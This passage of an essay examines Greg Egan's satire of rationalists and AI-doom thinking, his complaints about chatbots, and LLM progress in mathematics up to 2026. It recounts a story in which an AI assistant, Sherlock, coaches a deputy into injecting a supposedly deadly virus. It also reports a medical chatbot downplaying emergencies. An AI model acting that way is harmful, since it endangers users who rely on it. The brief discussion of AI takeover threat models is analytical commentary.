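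On the other side, the reviewer believes that a well-made criticism of Bostrom or Hanson would win votes on LessWrong, and describes a subculture whose factions hate each other. A cult in the ordinary sense has a leader who can stop such disputes. The word "cult" probably fits some corners of the movement, above all the Zizians, but it is too strong for the many people who read the blogs, argue with them and give some money to charity. A commenter said that Egan had left out the effective altruists who buy malaria nets and save a great many African lives, and that they would make a boring story. Buying nets is also very nearly what Egan said he would do with his own $100,000.

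In a footnote, the reviewer partly withdraws the complaint about missing counterarguments. The reviewer reasons that counterarguments take up a lot of words without advancing a plot, so perhaps a story may make fun of the movement's grandiosity and leave its ideas for somewhere else. Omitting the counterarguments would be a mistake only if Egan wanted to persuade readers that the ideas don't deserve consideration at all. This seems fair to the novella. Egan had argued about seed AI in the *Aurealis* interview and about made-up probabilities on Baez's blog, but someone who knows only the story won't see the reasons for his verdict.

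### "Didicosm" and the guesses about his motives

Another LessWrong member was much angrier about Egan's story "Didicosm" (2023). In it, a man tells his daughter Charlotte that the universe is infinite, and kills himself believing he will live on in a better world. Charlotte traces the idea to a popular science book. She becomes a cosmologist and helps show that the universe is finite. The book's author then announces that there must be infinitely many finite universes.

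That author is partly a caricature of Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI. The story has a passing joke about a time when people with political power believed that AI was about to bootstrap itself to superintelligence. The angry reviewer complained that Egan never has the character use Tegmark's real arguments. One commenter added that a writer cannot show a fear to be foolish by setting a story in a future where nothing came of it. Both objections are sound. Still, "Didicosm" makes the case about Anna more seriously, because Charlotte's father dies because of an idea that most readers of such a book would have found just exciting.

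In the comments under the two reviews, LessWrong members guessed at why Egan dislikes them so much when he shares so many of their premises. Egan was not there to answer. One suggestion was the narcissism of small differences, Freud's phrase for the special hostility between people who are nearly alike. On awful.systems, a forum where people make fun of rationalists, a commenter under the post *Greg Egan's 2010 novel, Zendegi, has a few scenes satirizing rationalists* wrote that Egan was just the kind of person they would have expected to find among rationalists. Another imagined that his satire must have felt like "being stabbed by William Gibson".

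Branwen suspected that Egan's motives were political. Egan cares a great deal about Iran and about Australia's treatment of refugees, and Branwen thought he regarded anything that distracted from such causes as an enemy. Egan's comments on Baez's blog lend this some support, since refugee support was one of the causes he named there. But wanting to help refugees is also an ordinary reason to think that money for Friendly AI would do more good elsewhere.

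Someone else proposed that science fiction writers drift towards commentary on contemporary society because it has higher status. That explanation fits Egan poorly, since he wrote *Dichronauts*.

Several people thought that Egan was uncomfortable with his fans. One commenter on "Didicosm" suspected that he feared, or even felt guilty about, spreading exciting falsehoods that would wreck some readers' lives. Another took him at his word, as someone who thinks machine minds are possible but finds the current claims about them silly and unsupported. The best evidence for discomfort came from a fan who described reading ChatGPT the chapter of *Diaspora* in which a new software mind becomes self-aware, to help ChatGPT understand itself. The "Gorgon" reviewer replied that this was exactly the kind of thing Egan was reacting to.

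## His posts on chatbots and AGI, 2022–2026

Egan thinks software could be conscious, but in his posts he treats chatbots as shoddy products. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict and produce language. Many people who build LLMs expect them to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most of the intellectual work people can do.

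Egan joined Mastodon on 28 October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and he also posts on Bluesky. He writes mostly about mathematics and physics. In a typical post, he shows without calculus that a line through two random points in a square has a two in three chance of crossing opposite sides. He occasionally jokes about mind uploading. After reading about the wiring diagram of a female fruit fly's brain, he wrote a lonely-hearts advertisement for an uploaded fly seeking company in "the long, icy eternity of virtual immortality".

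### Complaints about products

In 2024 Egan pointed his followers to the free first chapter of *AI Snake Oil*, a book in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to distinguish AI that works from AI that doesn't. His own complaints tend to be about something he has just seen. In November 2025 Google's AI overview described the weather in his suburb as "currently sunny" at 10:23 pm. Egan asked whether this was why Google was building new data centres and spending billions of dollars on chips.

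In February 2026, after listening to two nights of radio about "griefbots", chatbots that imitate the dead, he urged people to tell their loved ones now what they needed to hear, "with your own voice and your own intention", before "some slimy techbro" could exploit their loss. His criticism is consistent with his novel *Permutation City*, because the copies in it reproduce the workings of a brain, while a griefbot only imitates how somebody talked. He had explored a more serious version of the idea at length in *Zendegi*, where a dying man tries to leave a partial copy of himself to guide his young son.

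Later that month he quoted a Guardian report on ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical chatbot. Researchers had given it test cases, and in 51.6% of those where the patient needed to go to hospital immediately, it recommended staying at home or booking a routine appointment. It was also nearly 12 times more likely to play down the symptoms if the "patient" mentioned a friend who thought it was nothing serious. In March he shared an article reporting that biased autocomplete changed people's opinions as they wrote. Warning them about the bias, before or afterwards, did not help.

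Someone who fears AI doom could have shared all of these. The autocomplete study might worry that person more than it worries Egan, since the failure of warnings would help an AI that wanted to influence people.

Egan also joked about LLMs in the autumn of 2025, posting a mock advertising slogan for them on 25 October and making a joke about chatbot calculus and a fallen bridge. These jokes, too, are about whether the products are any good. In "Understudies", a story published that October, he asked instead who would benefit from a technology that worked, as he had in 2008 when he complained about anti-egalitarian transhumanists. In the story, rich children grow up with a "digital Cyrano" that talks them into the best jobs, and four friends train together to compete with them.

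He came closest to addressing AI doom on 3 November 2025, when he shared on Bluesky an MIT Technology Review article that calls AGI a conspiracy theory. The usual doom scenario requires AGI, so it would not happen if AGI is not coming. But sharing the article is a weaker statement than making its argument himself, and comparing belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, like using the word "cult", doesn't show that the belief is false.

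### The wrong Greg Egan

Egan's distrust of software that summarises the web goes back at least to August 2012. Google had started showing a panel of facts beside its search results, and the panel for Egan contained a photo of Gregory K. Egan, a professor at Monash University in Melbourne. Nielsen Hayden (2012) complained in *Google, the stupidity amplifier* that two weeks of effort had failed to fix the error.

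Egan explained in the comments that the photo had disappeared for a while only because a Spanish blogger had deleted a copy that an Italian blogger had mislabelled. Google's software then found the professor's picture on the university's site and attached it to the novelist again, this time without a mislabelled copy as its source. "I guess that's what they call 'machine learning'," Egan wrote.

Another commenter, John Mark Ockerbloom, explained that databases of this kind easily store a positive fact, such as the address of an author's portrait, but that recording the absence of a portrait is much more awkward. Egan keeps photos of himself off the web, so the panel should have had no picture, but the software treated the absence as a gap to fill. A former Google employee, Mark Chu-Carroll, added that the company received millions of requests a day even after filtering out the obvious spam,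 and that each took at least five minutes to check. At that rate, checking one million requests would take more than 10,000 people a full working day. Nielsen Hayden found this interesting but did not think it excused spreading false information after someone had pointed out the error.

The problem came back, and in June 2016 Egan announced an update called "Google: Still Stupid" on *Greg Egan's Blog*. On his page about the affair, he wrote that it showed how laughable it was to think Google would "ever" be able to use its "relentlessly over-hyped 'AI'" to make sense of information on the web.

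LessWrong members argued about that page in 2024, in the comments on the review of "Death and the Gorgon". Gwern Branwen called it crankery. He thought a search engine should show whatever it can find, errors included, and that Egan was demanding one true answer that no search engine could supply. The reviewer replied that Egan was complaining about the panel, which showed one man's biography with another man's face as though they belonged together. The reviewer thought Egan had made an overconfident prediction about the machine learning of the day, but had not denied that a machine could think.

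The reviewer's account is fairer. People can judge a list of links for themselves, but a panel presents its contents as fact. Egan was still wrong about "ever". As another commenter pointed out, after only eight years Google's Gemini models could make sense of plenty of information on the web. The word was a strange choice, since Egan expected to see conscious software in his lifetime.

### Sherlock

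"Death and the Gorgon" contains Egan's most careful criticism of chatbots. The sheriff's department is trying out Sherlock, an AI assistant from a company called Learning Re Enforcement (a pun on reinforcement learning, which trains AI by rewarding it). Beth's deputy, Ken, adores it, and Beth indulges him. He and Sherlock swap puns, and it writes a rap song about how they would take a bullet for each other.

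Ken then goes undercover as "DarkCardinal", a terminally ill man who might kill for a place in the charity's vault. He can't act, so Sherlock feeds him his lines. To test his loyalty, his contact tells him to inject himself with a supposedly deadly virus. Sherlock predicts that DarkCardinal would think it over and then do it, and Ken puts the needle in his arm. Beth realises too late that Sherlock had "no real conception of what might happen if its words were acted on".

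The reviewer found this realistic for a model of about GPT-4's ability, saying that a human colleague feeding Ken his lines would have thought about what the injection would do to him. One commenter disagreed, expecting Anthropic's Claude to know that injecting a deadly virus might kill someone. Another blamed the question, arguing that a model would tell users not to take the injection themselves, but that the right answer to what a devoted cultist would do is that he would take it. This commenter added that anyone who had read about the 1978 Jonestown massacre would predict that Jim Jones's followers would drink the poison, and that predicting this would not make someone a bad friend.

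That is true, but a good friend who saw you about to act on the prediction would interrupt. Whether a model would probably depends on how much information it has about the situation and what its makers have instructed it to do. Newer models may well interrupt, which would make Sherlock a poor guide to AI in ten years. The scene still works as a warning to a police force that buys a model now without checking how the software interprets its task.

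It is also surprisingly close to what Yudkowsky fears. Sherlock does its narrow task without hostility toward Ken, but the task doesn't include keeping him alive.

Beth's contempt for the friendship raises the question of what would count as evidence of a mind. One commenter also guessed that LLMs are not people, but he asked how anyone could tell, if conversation as good as some people's counts for nothing. Anyone who dismisses every sign of a mind as imitation could keep doing so even after machines became conscious. Egan should take this objection seriously, because he worried in 1998 that programmers would create a suffering mind before they noticed. The reviewer thinks that LLMs might conceivably matter morally, but that taking a chatbot's words literally is the wrong way to find out.

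### How an LLM finds a proof

Mathematics is the subject Egan knows best, and by the spring of 2026 LLMs were becoming good at it. On 9 May, Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026) recommended the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers's account of using ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. In under two hours, the model found a result that he thought would make "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD".

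The same day, in a reply about AI proofs, Egan (2026) noted that when people used computers to calculate trigonometric tables or to check the many cases of the four-colour theorem, they knew exactly what procedure the machine was following, and so how much time and memory a bigger problem would need. Nobody knows this for an LLM, but Egan guessed that it effectively collects relevant proofs from the literature, breaks them into small steps, and tries combinations of steps until one solves the problem. He called it impressive that a machine could do these things at all, even imperfectly. But if he was roughly right, the method would "eventually hit the same kind of scaling issues" as any other search through combinations.

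There are about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> ways to choose ten steps from a thousand, and about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> ways to choose twenty, so doubling the length of the proof makes the search about a billion billion times longer.

A clever search avoids most of the combinations. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to pick promising moves and estimate who was winning, so it could ignore nearly all other moves. If a model could narrow a thousand possible steps to the best five each time, a ten-step proof would need fewer than ten million attempts, but a twenty-step proof would still need about 95 trillion. Egan expected pruning to be much harder for proofs than for Go. A likely reason is that every game of Go ends with a winner, which gives a program plenty to learn from, while it can be very hard to tell whether an unfinished proof can be completed.

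Mathematicians can also get around the problem by proving a smaller result first and then using it as a single step. If someone can guess what a twenty-step proof should establish halfway, they need only two ten-step searches, and the total falls from 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> to about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Guessing good intermediate results is a large part of mathematical talent. People find very long proofs this way despite having small memories and thinking slowly, so the number of combinations alone isn't enough to show that an LLM will get stuck.

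Some of what happened in 2026 fits Egan's guess. The AI engineer François Charton told Physics World that LLMs had proved useful for finding similar problems and proofs in past literature, which is the first step of Egan's procedure. But the same article discusses one of Paul Erdős's problems, number 1196 in a well-known collection, which an LLM solved with an approach that human mathematicians had not taken.

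Another Erdős problem gives similarly mixed evidence. It asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and in May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about the answer. According to Scientific American, most experts had tried to prove the conjecture, and few people would have pursued such a tedious construction without some hint that it would work. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said that AI's advantage was that it could try all the known methods and also "play for longer and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. His account describes a search guided by good judgement about where to look.

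Egan had asked the people building LLMs to make their workings more transparent, and OpenAI went a little way towards this in August, when it released ten new proofs. Willison (2026) reports that a model had written an account of how the proofs were produced, based on reasoning records that OpenAI kept private. OpenAI said each proof cost under $2,000. As Willison noted, it did not reveal how many problems it had spent that much on without success, which anyone trying to work out how the method scales would need to know.

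### The Navier–Stokes proof

A much harder test came in September. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", reaching infinite speed. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI announced on the 8th that 10,000 AI agents had found a flow that does. Cook (2026) notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that verifying the proof took 17 hours in Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

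The flow in that proof needs an outside force to push the fluid. Scientific American explains that the proof solves the prize problem as written, but not the version many experts had in mind. The magazine also reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI would not say whether it had trained the model on users' data, which might have included private prompts he and Levent Alpöge wrote. If the model learned from those prompts, people may have supplied part of the idea, leaving the agents with less searching to do.

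Egan said "eventually" and named no limit, so the proof doesn't refute him. But it makes his guess much less useful to anyone who hopes that LLMs will soon stop improving, because any limit lies beyond a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

Computer-checked proofs now test Egan's older claim that people can understand anything with enough patience and "a very large notebook". The mathematician David Bessis, whom Physics World also discusses, warns that people can't always follow a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts. Egan would presumably expect them to understand it eventually.

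### Mistakes, general ability and danger

LLMs can be extremely capable where something reliable checks their work and still be dangerous to trust elsewhere, so their record in mathematics is compatible with a chatbot missing half of all emergencies. Lean rejects a wrong proof, so an agent's mistake wastes time and electricity, but the agent can try again. A patient who stays at home with a heart attack may not get a chance to ask again. Egan's examples are good reasons not to rely on a chatbot for medical advice, but they are weak evidence of what LLMs will be able to do in five years.

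The proofs also don't show that LLMs can do everything. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics. The "seed AI" that Egan mocked in 2008 would also have to find better ways of building AI, which takes more than proving theorems. No tool like Lean can immediately check whether a new method works, because testing it requires training a model.

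That is a reason to doubt, as Egan does, that such a program would suddenly rewrite itself into a godlike intelligence. It is less reassuring about slower progress, because AI can speed up research by helping people with their experiments long before it can invent the best methods alone.

The argument about doom would remain open even if LLMs stopped improving. Somebody might build AGI another way, and Egan can hardly call that impossible, since he thinks a computer could have everything a human mind has. Conversely, an LLM's ability to prove theorems is no evidence of bad intentions, and even one that could do any intellectual job would not necessarily kill anyone. To do so, it would need the power to get its way, and either goals that conflicted with ours or a careless enough way of pursuing the goals we gave it. The mistakes Egan collects don't show that LLMs are safe, and such mistakes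 become more dangerous as people give the software more to do.
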